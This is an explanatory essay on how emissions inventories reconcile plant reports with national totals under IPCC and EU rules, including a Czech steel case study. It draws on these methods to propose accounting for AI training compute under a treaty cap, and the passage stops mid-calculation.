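# Reconciling facility reports with national totals: emissions inventories as a model for AI compute accounting

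## How emissions and AI compute are counted at several levels

A national greenhouse gas inventory is a country's yearly estimate of all its greenhouse gas emissions, arranged by source category, such as power stations, steelworks, road traffic and livestock. Governments submit these inventories under the United Nations climate convention and compile them with methods from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. Many governments also make large plants report their own emissions. A tonne of carbon dioxide (CO2) from a power station can therefore appear in both the national estimate for the power sector and the operator's own report. Inventory compilers compare the two and try to explain the gaps.

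Proposals to limit AI by treaty face a similar counting problem. Such a treaty could, for example, cap training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A cap would have little effect unless someone could count operations across companies and countries that have reasons to understate them. Emissions accounting is a useful precedent because plant operators can also gain by underreporting, and the people who compile inventories have had decades to learn which gaps between totals don't come from deliberate misreporting.

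### Activity data and emission factors

Most emissions estimates are a multiplication. Activity data give the amount of something people did, such as tonnes of coal burned. An emission factor gives the emissions per unit of that activity. For ordinary steam coal, Garg, Kainou and Pulles (2006), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter on energy in the IPCC's 2006 guidelines, supply a default heat content of 25.8 terajoules (TJ) per 1,000 tonnes and a default emission factor of 94.6 tonnes of CO2 per TJ. A plant that burns 1,000 tonnes then emits

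1,000 t coal × 25.8 TJ per 1,000 t × 94.6 t CO2 per TJ ≈ 2,441 t CO2.

The emission factor is calculated from the coal's carbon content. Coal of this type holds about 25.8 kg of carbon per gigajoule, which is the same number as its heat content only by coincidence. The default factor is based on all the carbon burning, in which case each kilogram becomes 44/12 kg of CO2.

Real coal varies a good deal around these defaults. Garg and colleagues put the 95 percent range for heat content at 19.9 to 30.5 TJ per 1,000 tonnes, so burning 1,000 tonnes could emit from about 1,880 to 2,890 tonnes of CO2 even with the emission factor held fixed. The emission factor per unit of energy varies by only about 5 percent either way. Compilers therefore remove most of the uncertainty about the fuel when they use the right heat content to convert tonnes into energy.

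The guidelines sort methods into three tiers, according to how much local information they use. Tier 1 applies default emission factors to national fuel statistics. Tier 2 uses similar statistics but with factors specific to the country's own fuels. Tier 3 relies on detailed models or on measurements at individual plants. These tiers date from 2006. The IPCC's *Stationary Combustion* (2019), a chapter in the later refinement of the guidelines, leaves the choice of method and emission factors unchanged for boilers, furnaces and turbines.

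Plant data usually belong to Tier 3 because an operator can weigh the coal, send samples to a laboratory and say which boiler burned it, none of which a statistician can do from a national average. But the tier depends on what the operator actually did. The IPCC's *Use of Facility–Specific Data in National Greenhouse Gas Inventories*, a bulletin from a 2011 expert meeting that did not go through formal IPCC review, gives the example of a plant that multiplies its own fuel use by a sector-wide factor. The plant's figure is probably no more accurate than the inventory compiler's and may be equivalent to it.

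According to the bulletin, where a country has good energy statistics, plant reports on CO2 will mostly improve the split between sectors and barely change the national total. They help more with methane and nitrous oxide, because emissions of these gases depend on how a plant burns its fuel as well as on what the fuel contains. In its refined guidance on data collection, the IPCC (2019) therefore warns compilers not to assume that facility data are an improvement.

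### What emissions trading requires of a plant

An emissions trading system caps the combined emissions of the plants it covers. Each operator must surrender one allowance for every tonne it emits, and operators can trade allowances. An error in a plant's report therefore changes how many allowances its operator must surrender.

In the European Union's system, the operator first writes a monitoring plan, which lists the fuels and materials entering the plant, the meters and scales that measure them, and the laboratory analyses that determine their carbon content. A public authority approves the plan. During the year, the operator either calculates emissions from measured fuels and materials or measures CO2 in the stack. It then reports the annual total, and an independent, accredited verifier checks the report against the plan and the underlying records. The figures that pass this check are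 the plant's verified emissions.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2066* (2018) sets out the monitoring and reporting rules, including general principles such as completeness, consistency and accuracy. The legal database FAOLEX describes the regulation as covering activity data as well as emissions. An inventory compiler needs both. The IPCC bulletin says that access to emissions totals alone is often of limited value, because a compiler cannot judge a figure without the fuel data and factors behind it. Errors can remain even after verification, because verifiers may work to a materiality level, a size below which they treat an error as unimportant.

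Facility reporting also exists without emissions trading. In its inventory for 1990 to 2021, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) described a programme that required more than 8,000 facilities and suppliers to report each year, generally if they emitted the equivalent of at least 25,000 tonnes of CO2. The EPA ran its own electronic checks on the reports and asked companies to explain or correct anything flagged.

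### The reference approach

Plant reports and sector estimates both start from the place where fuel burns. The reference approach starts from the mine, the well and the border: it estimates a country's CO2 from the fuel supplied to it. Treanton, Ibitoye and colleagues (2006), in *Reference Approach*, set out the calculation, which begins for each primary fuel with

apparent consumption = production + imports − exports − international bunkers − stock change.

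International bunkers are fuel for ships and aircraft on international journeys. The compiler converts apparent consumption into carbon, subtracts carbon that is not burned as fuel (such as bitumen in roads or naphtha that chemical plants use as a raw material), allows for any carbon left in ash or soot, and multiplies by 44/12. The compiler leaves production of refined products such as gasoline out of the formula because their carbon is already counted in the crude oil.

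The reference approach works because carbon is conserved. Carbon that enters an economy as fuel must end up in the air, in a product, in ash or in a storage tank, so an inventory compiler can add up the total without knowing who burned the fuel. This makes the estimate relatively independent of the sector estimates and useful as a check on them. Treanton and colleagues put the usual gap between the two estimates at 5 percent or less. In theory the reference approach should give the higher figure, since some carbon leaks from pipelines and refineries before it reaches a burner.

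Larger gaps have many possible causes, including high losses in gas distribution, unrecorded fuel use, stocks that customers built up, and rough heat values for crude oil. The check is also weak for big exporters. If a country produces 500 units of fuel and exports 450, its apparent consumption is 50 units. A 5 percent error in the production figure is 25 units, or half of apparent consumption.

Treanton and colleagues tell compilers to investigate even small differences between supply and demand statistics if they are consistently in the same direction. Garg and colleagues say that a difference of exactly zero is also suspect and should be handled as if the country had given no figure. Independent statistics almost never match perfectly, so a perfect match suggests that someone adjusted one side to fit the other.

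### The reconciliation identity

A comparison between plant reports and a national inventory can take the form of one identity:

national total = facility reports + sources outside coverage + adjustments for definition and timing + residual.

Coverage is the part of the national total that facility reports are meant to include. Cars, farms and plants below a reporting threshold fall outside it. Adjustments for definition account for emissions that facility reports and the national inventory classify differently. A steelworks may report one figure for its furnaces and chemical processes together, while the inventory separates fuel combustion from industrial processes. Adjustments for timing account for different reporting periods and later corrections. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/1208* (2020) provides for recalculation, in which a country revises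 inventories it has already submitted because its methods or data have changed. Plant reports normally stay unchanged once the authorities have accepted them, according to the IPCC bulletin, so the two totals can diverge years after the emissions occurred.

The residual is the gap that remains between the totals after adjusting for every known difference. In an invented example, an inventory puts a country's emissions from industrial fuel combustion at 100 million tonnes. Covered plants report 85 million, but 5 million of that comes from chemical processes and belongs elsewhere in the inventory. Plants below the reporting threshold emit an estimated 17 million. The adjusted total is 85 − 5 + 17 = 97 million tonnes, which leaves a residual of 3 million. This residual needs investigation only if it exceeds the tolerance, which is the largest gap that the people comparing the totals accept without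 further explanation.

The guidelines contain a close relative of this identity. The IPCC (2019) formula for combining plant reports with national statistics is

sector emissions = (national activity data − facility activity data) × emission factor + facility emissions.

The compiler works out how much fuel was burned outside the reporting plants, estimates the emissions from it, and adds the plants' own figures. This gives a complete total, but the formula has no term for disagreement. If a plant understates both its fuel use and its emissions, the compiler counts the missing fuel in the bracketed term, as if it had been burned elsewhere. The formula is therefore much less useful for catching false reports than for completing an inventory. The IPCC documents also use "residual" for this unreported remainder, which in the identity above belongs mostly under sources outside coverage.

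A compiler who builds an inventory from plant reports cannot also use those reports to test it. The EPA cautions that facility data may not be suitable for quality checks on a category when they are the primary source for it. A small difference between the inventory and the plant reports is informative only if the two could realistically have differed.

The IPCC bulletin also lists reasons why facility data may be incomplete, and these differ greatly in their importance for enforcement. A reporting threshold leaves a known gap, so a compiler can estimate the emissions below it. The size of the gap is unknown when plants are missing from every list or choose not to report. Their emissions end up in the residual, provided that the national total comes from a source that still covers their fuel.

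### Units of AI compute

Compute estimates also come from multiplying quantities together. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. An AI chip is a processor built to do many of these operations at once, and its peak speed is the theoretical maximum number it can do per second. A chip-hour is one AI chip used for one hour.

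No chip runs at its peak speed throughout a training run. It waits for data from memory and from other chips, and sometimes it stands idle after a fault. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the share of theoretical peak speed that goes into operations the model needs. Hence

training FLOP = chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × peak speed × MFU.

A run on 10,000 chips for 1,000 hours uses 10^7 chip-hours. If each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, and model FLOP utilization (MFU) is 40 percent, the run uses 10^7 × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 1.44 × 10^25 FLOP. Chip-hours correspond to activity data in an emissions inventory, and peak speed times utilization corresponds to the emission factor.

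A chip can perform more operations than a model needs, because developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again later. Hardware FLOP utilization counts these repeated calculations, while MFU leaves them out. Training alternates between a forward pass through the model and a backward pass that takes about twice as much computation, so a developer that repeats the whole forward pass performs four units of work where the model needs three. In the example, hardware utilization would be about 53 percent and the count would be 1.92 × 10^25 FLOP, a third higher than the count based on MFU, even if every report were accurate. A treaty would have to specify which count it uses, as well as the number format, because chips have higher peak speeds in less precise arithmetic.

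Utilization is much less certain than the carbon content of coal. It depends on the model, the software and the network between the chips, and engineers keep improving it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by researchers at the US institute RAND, lists estimating the best achievable MFU for a given workload and cluster as an open research problem.

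### Three possible ledgers

Three kinds of record could be used in a compute account. Meters in data centers could record how much electricity the chips drew and when, though converting the readings to FLOP requires assumptions about the hardware and the workload. Developers and data-center operators could declare the compute they used or hosted, much as a plant operator reports its emissions. A government could estimate the national chip total, meaning all AI chips located in the country, from production, trade and retirement data. Since chips differ in speed, such totals are often expressed in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same combined peak speed. The chip total is the closest to a reference approach, since it starts from supply and does not depend on developers' declarations.

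A cap on training compute would need all three to agree because a violation hidden from one can show up in another. Suppose a treaty limits any single training run to 10^25 FLOP, and the developer in the example above declares 9 × 10^24. The declaration alone looks compliant, but meter readings from the data center could show 10,000 chips running under heavy load for 1,000 hours. That is more compute than the declared run would use, and the developer would have to explain the rest. If the developer instead does the excess work in a building that no inspector knows about, the meter readings and the declaration agree. Only the chip total could then reveal that several thousand chips are missing from the known sites.

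Baker and colleagues divide the problem similarly. Inspectors would have to check that developers use compute as they claim, that the use of known AI data centers is fully accounted for, and that nobody has hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips. One of their proposals is close to how emissions are reconciled. Inspectors would estimate an expected total with instruments such as power meters, then check that declared workloads add up to it.

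The analogy is weakest at the chip total. Most fuel supplied to a country is burned, so supply is a good estimate of emissions. Chips, however, can sit in a warehouse, serve models to users or run weather models instead of training AI, and the hours spent that way leave no stock to count later. Multiplying a country's chips by hours and peak speed therefore gives a ceiling on training compute, perhaps a very high one. A gap of only 5 percent between that ceiling and the declared training runs would be remarkable. The terms for coverage and definition would have to account for a much larger share of the total than they usually do between the reference approach and the sector estimates, and errors in them could hide a large violation.

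No one yet keeps any of the three kinds of record in order to reconcile it with the others. Data centers meter electricity to pay for it and to run their equipment, some developers disclose training compute, and researchers estimate chip stocks, but no treaty requires anyone to make the figures match. Baker and colleagues think verification is eventually achievable, but caution that many of the technologies it would rely on have not yet been built or stress-tested.

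## The European Union's rules for comparing plant reports with national inventories

EU law makes every member state compare its plant reports with its national inventory each year. The procedure is in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/1208, which the European Commission adopted in August 2020 for data from 2021 onwards. Much of the regulation consists of blank tables that governments fill in and send to the Commission. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/1281* (2024) replaced several of these tables, including the two that use plant reports. The current consolidated text dates from 14 May 2024.

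The comparison matters for legal compliance as well as the quality of the statistics. Large plants fall under the EU's emissions trading system. Most other emissions, from cars, heating, farms, waste and small factories, count towards targets that Regulation (EU) 2018/842, the Effort Sharing Regulation, sets for each member state. Governments calculate these other emissions by subtracting what the plants reported from the national total, rather than adding them up source by source, so an error in either figure can change whether the target is met.

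### Verified emissions beside inventory emissions

Under Article 14, each government completes the table in Annex XII. Each row covers a source category, such as cement production or petroleum refining. The columns give the inventory's estimate, the verified emissions in that category, those emissions as a percentage of the estimate, and a comment. If the inventory gives 10,000 kilotonnes (kt) of CO2 for a category and plants reported 8,250 kt of it, the government enters 82.5 percent. Both figures are for emissions two years before the reporting year. The government must also describe in words the results of its consistency checks.

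The table starts with two rows for the whole country. One compares verified emissions with the inventory figure for all greenhouse gases, and the other makes the comparison for CO2 alone. Both leave land use, forestry and domestic flights out of the inventory figure, so the first ratio gives the share of a country's remaining emissions that plant reports cover. Further rows divide CO2 among power and heat production, refineries, branches of manufacturing such as paper and food, and industrial processes such as lime and ammonia production. Two short tables cover nitrous oxide from three chemical processes and perfluorocarbons from aluminium production. Road traffic and livestock have no rows because no plant reports them.

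To fill in the verified column, the compiler has to judge how to split a chemical works' verified total between its boilers and its reactions, because the inventory separates fuel combustion from industrial processes. At the most detailed level of the table, governments must make this split only where possible.

Governments can also enter one of four codes instead of a number. "Not occurring" means the country has no such emissions. "Included elsewhere" means the emissions are reported in another row, and "confidential" means the government is withholding the figure, for example because a category contains only one company. "Negligible" means the category may contain some verified emissions, but they make up less than 5 percent of its total.

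Emissions marked "included elsewhere" are still counted in another category, but those marked "negligible" can be left out of the total. In a category of 20,000 kt, the 5 percent limit would allow almost 1,000 kt of verified emissions to go without a figure. Confidential entries can also cause problems when someone later adds up the categories. According to the UNFCCC's *Report on the individual review of the annual submission* (2022), a review of the EU's 2020 inventory under the UN climate convention, Sweden had marked 13 subcategories as confidential, down from 176 in 2018. The reviewers noticed that total emissions were lower in the EU's ranking of its most important sources than in its main reporting tables. The EU explained that the ranking left out confidential emissions. This gap existed within the inventory itself, before any comparison with plant reports, and the reviewers still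 wanted the EU to publish the total amount missing.

### The combined row for iron and steel

Iron and steel get an extra row because a steelworks' carbon falls under many inventory categories. Coke ovens turn coal into coke, and their emissions belong under the manufacture of solid fuels. Blast furnaces use the coke to remove oxygen from iron ore, and the resulting CO2 usually counts as a process emission. The furnaces also give off a gas that the works can burn for heat or send to a power station, where its emissions may count under public electricity production.

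In an invented example, an inventory assigns 2 million tonnes (Mt) of CO2 to coke ovens, 3 Mt to fuel combustion in steelmaking and 5 Mt to the steelmaking process. The steelworks reports 9.8 Mt for the whole site. If the compiler enters all of that in the process row and marks the other two rows "included elsewhere", reported emissions in the process row are 196 percent of the inventory figure. In the combined row, they are 98 percent of the inventory's 10 Mt. The 4.8 Mt discrepancy in the process row is therefore almost entirely due to classification.

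When categories are combined, errors in them can cancel out. Each member state also decides which categories to combine, and the formula in the table is only an illustration. The ratio for steel in one country may therefore include power stations that another country leaves out. The ratio is more useful for following one country over several years than for ranking countries.

### Why a ratio below 100 percent is often correct

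Trading-system reports are designed to cover only part of an economy. In most manufacturing categories they leave out small boilers and workshops, so verified emissions should be lower than the inventory's estimate. The table has a separate row for stationary combustion because the row for all fuel combustion also includes road vehicles.

Governments must leave some plants' verified emissions out of the comparison. Since the start of 2024, municipal waste incinerators with a thermal capacity above 20 megawatts have had to monitor and report their emissions under trading-system rules. The amended table excludes activities that the trading directive lists only for monitoring and verification, as well as shipping, according to the Polish text of the amendment, the European Commission's *Rozporządzenie wykonawcze Komisji (UE) 2024/1281* (2024). The inventory still counts the fossil CO2 from an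 incinerator that supplies heat or power, so the ratio for that category is below 100 percent even though a verified figure exists for part of the gap.

A low ratio can hide errors too. Suppose an inventory gives 10 Mt for food processing and the large plants report 6 Mt. The ratio of 60 percent is right if small dairies and bakeries emit the other 4 Mt. If they emit only 3 Mt, the ratio is still 60 percent, but either the inventory is 1 Mt too high or the large plants left out 1 Mt. A compiler needs a separate estimate for the small firms, perhaps from fuel sales, to detect the missing 1 Mt, and even then can't tell from that estimate which figure is wrong.

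Changes in the ratio are probably more informative than its level. If it fell from 60 to 52 percent in a year when no large plant closed or left the trading system, the compiler would have a specific event to look for. A ratio above 100 percent also needs an explanation, because the plants in a category cannot emit more than the whole category. The compiler may have put a plant in the wrong row, or the plant operators and the compiler may have used different emission factors.

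A ratio close to 100 percent is informative only if the compiler did not take the inventory figure from the plant reports, and Annex XII has no column to show whether this happened. The European Commission is stricter about fluorinated gases, which are industrial gases used mainly in cooling, because Article 16 requires governments to say whether and how they used the data that companies had collected. For plants in the trading system, a reader has to look for this information in the inventory's descriptions of its methods. The Annex XII figures must go in a separate annex to the national inventory report, so the reader may need both documents to interpret a ratio.

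### Numerical tolerances for air pollutants and fuel

Annex XII sets no limit on how far a ratio may be from 100 percent. In the comment column, governments briefly summarize their checks and may explain the allocation further. Two other comparisons in the regulation have numerical tolerances.

Article 15 concerns carbon monoxide, sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and volatile organic compounds. Governments report these pollutants with their greenhouse gas inventories and again under a separate directive on air pollution. If the two national totals for a pollutant differ by more than 5 percent, the government must complete another table with the two figures, the difference and an explanation for each category. It can skip the table when the difference comes from corrected data errors or from the two laws covering different areas or activities. It must still describe the results of the comparison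 in words.

Under Article 17, governments calculate the reference approach for fossil fuels twice, once from the inventory data and once from the energy statistics they report under another EU regulation. They must describe any differences in writing. If total apparent consumption differs by more than 2 percent between the two calculations, they must also complete Annex XIV, which compares the figures fuel by fuel and has a column for explanations.

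These tolerances make sense because both sides are supposed to measure the same thing. A country has one total for sulphur dioxide and one for fuel consumption, so the expected difference is zero or close to it. Plant reports, however, cover only part of the inventory, and the expected share could be 95 percent for refineries and 10 percent for commercial buildings. A tolerance would have to apply to the difference from each category's expected share, which someone would first have to estimate independently. Declared training runs would need the same approach, since they would account for only part of the computing done on a country's AI chips.

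Crossing a tolerance does not put a country in breach of anything. It only creates a duty to explain. Staying below one proves less than it seems to, since the fuel test applies to the total. Take a country whose inventory records 1,000,000 terajoules (TJ) of fossil fuel. Its coal figure is 30,000 TJ higher than in the energy statistics, and its gas figure is 25,000 TJ lower. The net difference is 5,000 TJ, or 0.5 percent, well within the tolerance. Coal emits more CO2 per unit of energy, however. At the IPCC's default factors of 94.6 tonnes per TJ for steam coal and 56.1 for natural gas, the inventory's emissions are higher by

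30,000 × 94.6 − 25,000 × 56.1 ≈ 1.44 million tonnes of CO2.

That is about 2 percent of the country's fuel emissions if its fuels average 70 tonnes of CO2 per TJ. The difference falls within the tolerance because the tolerance is set in units of energy, while the inventory counts CO2. Anyone who sets a tolerance for a total should check whether the errors that matter can offset each other and keep the total within it.

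### National targets as a remainder

Annex XV is where the comparison begins to have legal consequences. As the European Commission originally wrote it, the calculation was

emissions under the national target = inventory total − verified plant emissions − CO2 from domestic aviation.

The inventory total excludes land use and forestry. The government then subtracts the result from its annual emission allocation, the amount the Effort Sharing Regulation allows it for the year. If the difference is negative, the country has exceeded its allocation. Countries can buy and sell these allocations, so an error in this calculation can gain or lose a country money.

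In a hypothetical country, the true inventory total is 100 Mt, plants under the trading system emit 38 Mt and domestic flights emit 0.5 Mt. That leaves 61.5 Mt under the national target. The country's allocation is 62 Mt. The following table shows how a 1 Mt error affects the calculation.

| Case | Inventory total (Mt) | Verified plant emissions (Mt) | Emissions under the national target (Mt) | Room under the allocation (Mt) |
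|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 100 | 38 | 61.5 | 0.5 |
| Plants leave out 1 Mt, but the inventory counts it | 100 | 37 | 62.5 | −0.5 |
| Plants leave out 1 Mt, and the inventory copies their reports | 99 | 37 | 61.5 | 0.5 |
| The inventory misses 1 Mt from farms | 99 | 38 | 60.5 | 1.5 |

In the second case, the operators save a million allowances and the government misses its target. This gives the government a reason to catch them, when it might otherwise be tempted to go easy on its own industry. The government has no such incentive in the third case, because the missing tonnes are left out of both figures and so don't change the result of the subtraction used to calculate the target. The fourth case helps the government, and a comparison with plant reports wouldn't expose it because farms don't report to the trading system.

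Subtraction also makes percentage errors larger. If the inventory total were 2 percent too high, at 102 Mt, emissions under the national target would come out at 63.5 Mt instead of 61.5 Mt, an error of 3.3 percent in the figure that determines compliance. The percentage error would be larger in a country where plants accounted for more of the total.

Unlike the reconciliation identity at the start, Annex XV has no separate term for the unexplained residual. Any error in the inventory or the plant reports ends up in the figure for cars, buildings, farms and small firms, even if none of them caused it. The totals therefore always balance, which is convenient for compliance but is no evidence that they are correct.

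### Keeping the two sides on the same definitions

Part of the 2024 amendment dealt with changes elsewhere that would have distorted this subtraction. One such change concerned wood burned in power stations. An inventory leaves CO2 from burning wood out of its energy total and counts the lost carbon under land use. The trading system used to count the same CO2 as zero, but since 2023 operators can do so only if the wood meets the EU's sustainability criteria.

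Suppose that plants in the invented country emit 0.3 Mt from wood that fails the criteria. Their verified emissions rise from 38 to 38.3 Mt, while the inventory total stays at 100 Mt. Emissions under the national target would fall to 61.2 Mt, even though emissions from cars and heating had not changed. The European Commission therefore told governments to count all CO2 from biomass in these plants as zero when they complete Annexes XII and XV. As a result, "verified emissions" in these two annexes can be lower than the total that operators reported. The operators' obligations under the trading system do not change.

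The exclusions for shipping and waste incinerators serve the same purpose. Lawmakers added both activities to the trading directive but did not want to change which emissions count towards national targets. Without the exclusions, governments could have subtracted emissions from these activities as plant emissions, which would have made the targets easier to meet.

Carbon storage needed a similar correction. Since 2024, the rules under the Paris Agreement have let countries deduct CO2 that they capture from burning biomass or from industrial processes and store permanently. The Effort Sharing Regulation does not allow the deduction for CO2 from biomass. Governments now enter this stored biomass CO2 as a negative number in a row of Annex XV and then subtract it, which adds it back to the total. If the invented country had stored 1 Mt of CO2 from biomass and reported a total of 99 Mt, the calculation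 would become 99 − (−1) − 38 − 0.5 = 61.5 Mt.

Operators and authorities can correct verified figures after the first deadline, so two people who download them on different days may get different totals. The original text set the cut-off for the data at five working days before the table was due. The European Commission later fixed it at 18:30 on 8 January for the preliminary inventory and 18:30 on 8 March for the final one. This rules out different download dates as the reason for a mismatch, though it doesn't make the data more accurate.

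None of these adjustments was especially difficult once someone had noticed the problem, but each became necessary because lawmakers changed one system for their own reasons and the change affected the other. A compute treaty would have the same problem if, for instance, one party began counting a new type of chip before the others did.

### Annual checks and comprehensive reviews

Governments send their inventories to the Commission by 15 January. The European Environment Agency, which collects environmental data for the EU, checks them for completeness and consistency, and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, helps compare the energy figures with its own. Governments receive the findings by 28 February and have until 15 March to respond. If an inventory still has gaps, the Commission estimates the missing data by 31 March and gives the government a week to comment. The national and EU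 inventories go to the United Nations on 15 April.

The result is thorough but slow. The European Environment Agency's *Annual European Union greenhouse gas inventory 1990-2024 and inventory document 2026* (2026), published on 17 April 2026, covers emissions only up to 2024. Governments also produce an approximate inventory for the previous year, which separates trading-system emissions from those under national targets where the data allow it. That may be fast enough for climate targets that run over several years, but a 1,000-hour AI training run takes six weeks and would be over before an inventory on either schedule reported it.

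Comprehensive reviews are less frequent and more thorough. The regulation originally scheduled them for 2027 and 2032, and the European Commission added one for 2025 after lawmakers changed the underlying law. Final reports are due by 30 August of the review year. Governments must complete Annex XV only in 2027 and 2032, each time for the five preceding years of data, starting with 2021 to 2025. A mistake about 2021 could therefore still be open to correction until 2027.

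A team of outside experts assists the Commission and the Environment Agency with these reviews. Experts may not review the inventory of their own country or one they helped compile. They examine the methods, the consistency of the figures over time, the reasons for any recalculations and any earlier recommendations that a government has not followed. They work mostly at a desk but can recommend a visit to the country. Governments must archive the emission factors and activity data behind their inventories and give reviewers access, subject to national confidentiality rules.

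Under Article 31, a technical correction is necessary when an inventory overestimates or underestimates a source by more than 0.05 percent of the country's total emissions excluding land use, or 500 kt of CO2 equivalent, whichever is smaller. In practice the 0.05 percent limit applies, because the 500 kt limit is smaller only for a country that emits more than 1,000 Mt a year, and no member state now emits that much.

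For the invented country with 100 Mt of emissions, the threshold is 50 kt. If 75 Mt of its emissions come from fossil fuels, a 2 percent difference in fuel consumption corresponds to roughly 1,500 kt, or 30 times the threshold. Although the threshold is meant for finding errors in a single source and the fuel comparison is for checking national totals, a government could pass the fuel comparison without filling in a table and later have to correct its inventory for a much smaller mistake.

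The government can respond to a finding with its own revised estimate. If the reviewers accept it, the new figure goes into the final report with a justification. A correction requires evidence that the inventory is wrong. A mismatch with plant reports is not enough by itself, because the error could be in the plant reports.

Technical corrections change the inventory but not the plants' verified emissions. In the third case in the table above, the plants left out 1 Mt and the inventory used their figures. If reviewers found the missing emissions and restored the inventory total to 100 Mt, emissions under the national target would rise from 61.5 to 62.5 Mt and the country would exceed its allocation. The missing emissions came from plants in the trading system, but they would count against the national target until the trading authorities corrected the plants' figures.

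## How two European countries explain the gaps by sector

Czechia and Austria both have large steelworks in the EU's emissions trading system, but they calculate the industry's emissions in opposite ways. Czech inventory compilers start from national energy statistics, and their figure for steel is about 30 percent higher than the steelworks' own reports. This gap shows how hard it can be to find the cause of a mismatch, even in an industry with few plants. Austrian compilers start from the plant reports, so the two records mostly agree. Their approach raises the question of how far agreement is evidence of accuracy when one figure is derived from the other.

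### A persistent gap in Czech steel

Kočí, Veselá and Slámová (2025), in *Možnost využití EU ETS 1 dat pro inventarizaci emisí v ocelářském průmyslu*, compared steel emissions data from the EU trading system with the Czech national inventory for 2018 to 2023. Two of the three work at the Czech Hydrometeorological Institute, which compiles the inventory. The team chose steel because the industry has only a few large plants, chiefly in Ostrava and Třinec, and practically all of them should be in the trading system. Small plants below the reporting threshold could therefore explain very little of any gap, and the team expected the two sources to match.

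They added fuel combustion and process emissions together, as in the EU's combined row for steel, because coke is both a fuel and a process input. The two totals rose and fell in the same years, but the inventory total was always higher, by around 30 percent. The article does not state whether this is a percentage of the plant total or of the inventory total. In an Annex XII table, the ratio of the plant total to the inventory total would be about 77 percent in the first case and 70 percent in the second.

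Kočí and colleagues put the uncertainty of the inventory estimate at about 5 percent but do not yet know the uncertainty of the plant reports. A gap of this size in the same direction for six years is unlikely to be random error. Steel accounted for about 5.5 percent of Czech emissions in 2023, so the gap is 1.3 to 1.7 percent of the national total, at least 25 times the 0.05 percent threshold at which EU reviewers must correct an error in an inventory. If the inventory is too high, the excess counts against the national target.

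A second comparison covered only fuel combustion. For solid fuels, the two sources differed by 10 to 22 percent, except in 2020 and 2021, when the gap was larger. For natural gas, they differed by about 30 percent throughout. But fuel combustion makes up only a quarter of the inventory's steel emissions, and the steelmaking process makes up the rest, so in a normal year at least three-quarters of the excess must come from the process estimate. Kočí and colleagues think a more detailed method will very probably lower that estimate.

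### One steelworks in both ledgers

Much of the difficulty comes from blast furnace gas, which contains enough carbon monoxide to be a useful fuel. Some of the carbon in the coke therefore becomes CO2 only when a boiler burns the gas, and that boiler may belong to another company.

Czech compilers avoid counting this carbon twice by assigning all the CO2 from furnace coke to the steelmaking process, wherever the gas burns. They calculate it from a carbon balance:

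carbon emitted = carbon in coke, hard coal, tar, scrap and electrodes − carbon in steel.

Multiplying the result by 44/12 converts it to CO2. Plant operators use different categories. In the trading system's questionnaire, they can assign each plant only one energy category and one industrial category, and the reports don't always distinguish gas used in the process from gas used as fuel.

Suppose a steelworks takes in 1,210 kilotonnes (kt) of carbon, nearly all of it in coke, and 10 kt of it leaves in the steel. The other 1,200 kt becomes 4,400 kt of CO2, which the inventory compiler enters in the process row. The works also burns natural gas, which adds 600 kt of CO2 to the combustion row. The operator knows that 1,500 kt of the 4,400 kt comes from boilers and heating furnaces that run on blast furnace gas, and reports it as combustion.

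| Row | Inventory (kt CO2) | Plant report, one permit (kt CO2) | Ratio | Plant report, separate power station (kt CO2) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steelmaking process | 4,400 | 2,900 | 66% | 2,900 | 66% |
| Fuel combustion in steelmaking | 600 | 2,100 | 350% | 1,100 | 183% |
| Both rows together | 5,000 | 5,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 80% |

When one permit covers the whole site, the inventory and the steelworks' report agree only on the combined row. In the last two columns, a neighbouring power station with its own permit burns part of the gas and emits 1,000 kt of CO2. The steelworks subtracts the carbon in that gas from its balance because it left the site, and the power station reports the CO2, but the inventory compiler still counts it under steel. The inventory is therefore 25 percent above the steelworks' report, although each ledger contains every tonne exactly once. The compiler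 would have to include the power station in the combined row to make the figures agree again.

Something similar may explain part of the Czech gap. Kočí and colleagues say some of the gas burns outside the steelworks, but they cannot yet tell how much. If this is the main cause, the national total is right and only the split between steel and electricity needs correcting. An overestimate of the coke that steelworks consumed would be more serious because it would also raise the national total. The combined steel row isn't enough to distinguish the two causes.

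The article also lists the questionnaire's limit of two categories as a cause. This explains why single rows disagree, but it doesn't explain the combined gap well, since moving a tonne from one steel row to the other leaves their sum unchanged. The limit could even make that gap look smaller, because coke ovens belong to a third inventory category, and an operator who has to report them under steel raises the plant total for steel.

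Slovakia handles the same problem with a carbon balance for the whole plant. Its compilers collect questionnaires from producers and fuel data from a national database, estimate every large flow of carbon, and divide the emissions among four inventory categories. They then check the sum against verified emissions. Kočí and colleagues report a difference of 0.10 percent.

### Fuel quantities and emission factors

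Czech compilers and plant operators both multiply the amount of each fuel burned by its heat content, its emission factor and an oxidation factor, which allows for carbon left unburned. The compilers take fuel quantities from the Czech Statistical Office, while operators use their own consumption records. For the other three terms, an operator can send fuel samples to an accredited laboratory or use the standard values that the Hydrometeorological Institute publishes every year.

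The table below compares the emission factors in the inventory with the average across plant reports, in tonnes of CO2 per terajoule (TJ).

| Fuel | Inventory, 2019 | Plants, 2019 | Inventory, 2023 | Plants, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | 55.4 | 55.4 | 55.9 | 56.4 |
| Coke | 107.0 | 128.5 | 107.0 | 107.0 |
| Coke-oven gas | 44.4 | 44.3 | 44.4 | 44.1 |
| Brown coal | 99.6 | 95.3 | 98.0 | 97.6 |

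By 2023, the two factors for each fuel were within 1 percent of each other, yet the overall gap had not closed. Emission factors therefore cannot be its main cause. For natural gas they even work in the wrong direction, because the plants' higher factor should make their reported emissions higher than the inventory's. The plants reported lower emissions because they reported burning less gas. The statistical office's consumption figure was up to 40 percent higher than theirs. With the 2023 factors, a difference of that size would leave the plants' emissions at

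(1 ÷ 1.4) × (56.449 ÷ 55.944) ≈ 72 percent of the inventory's.

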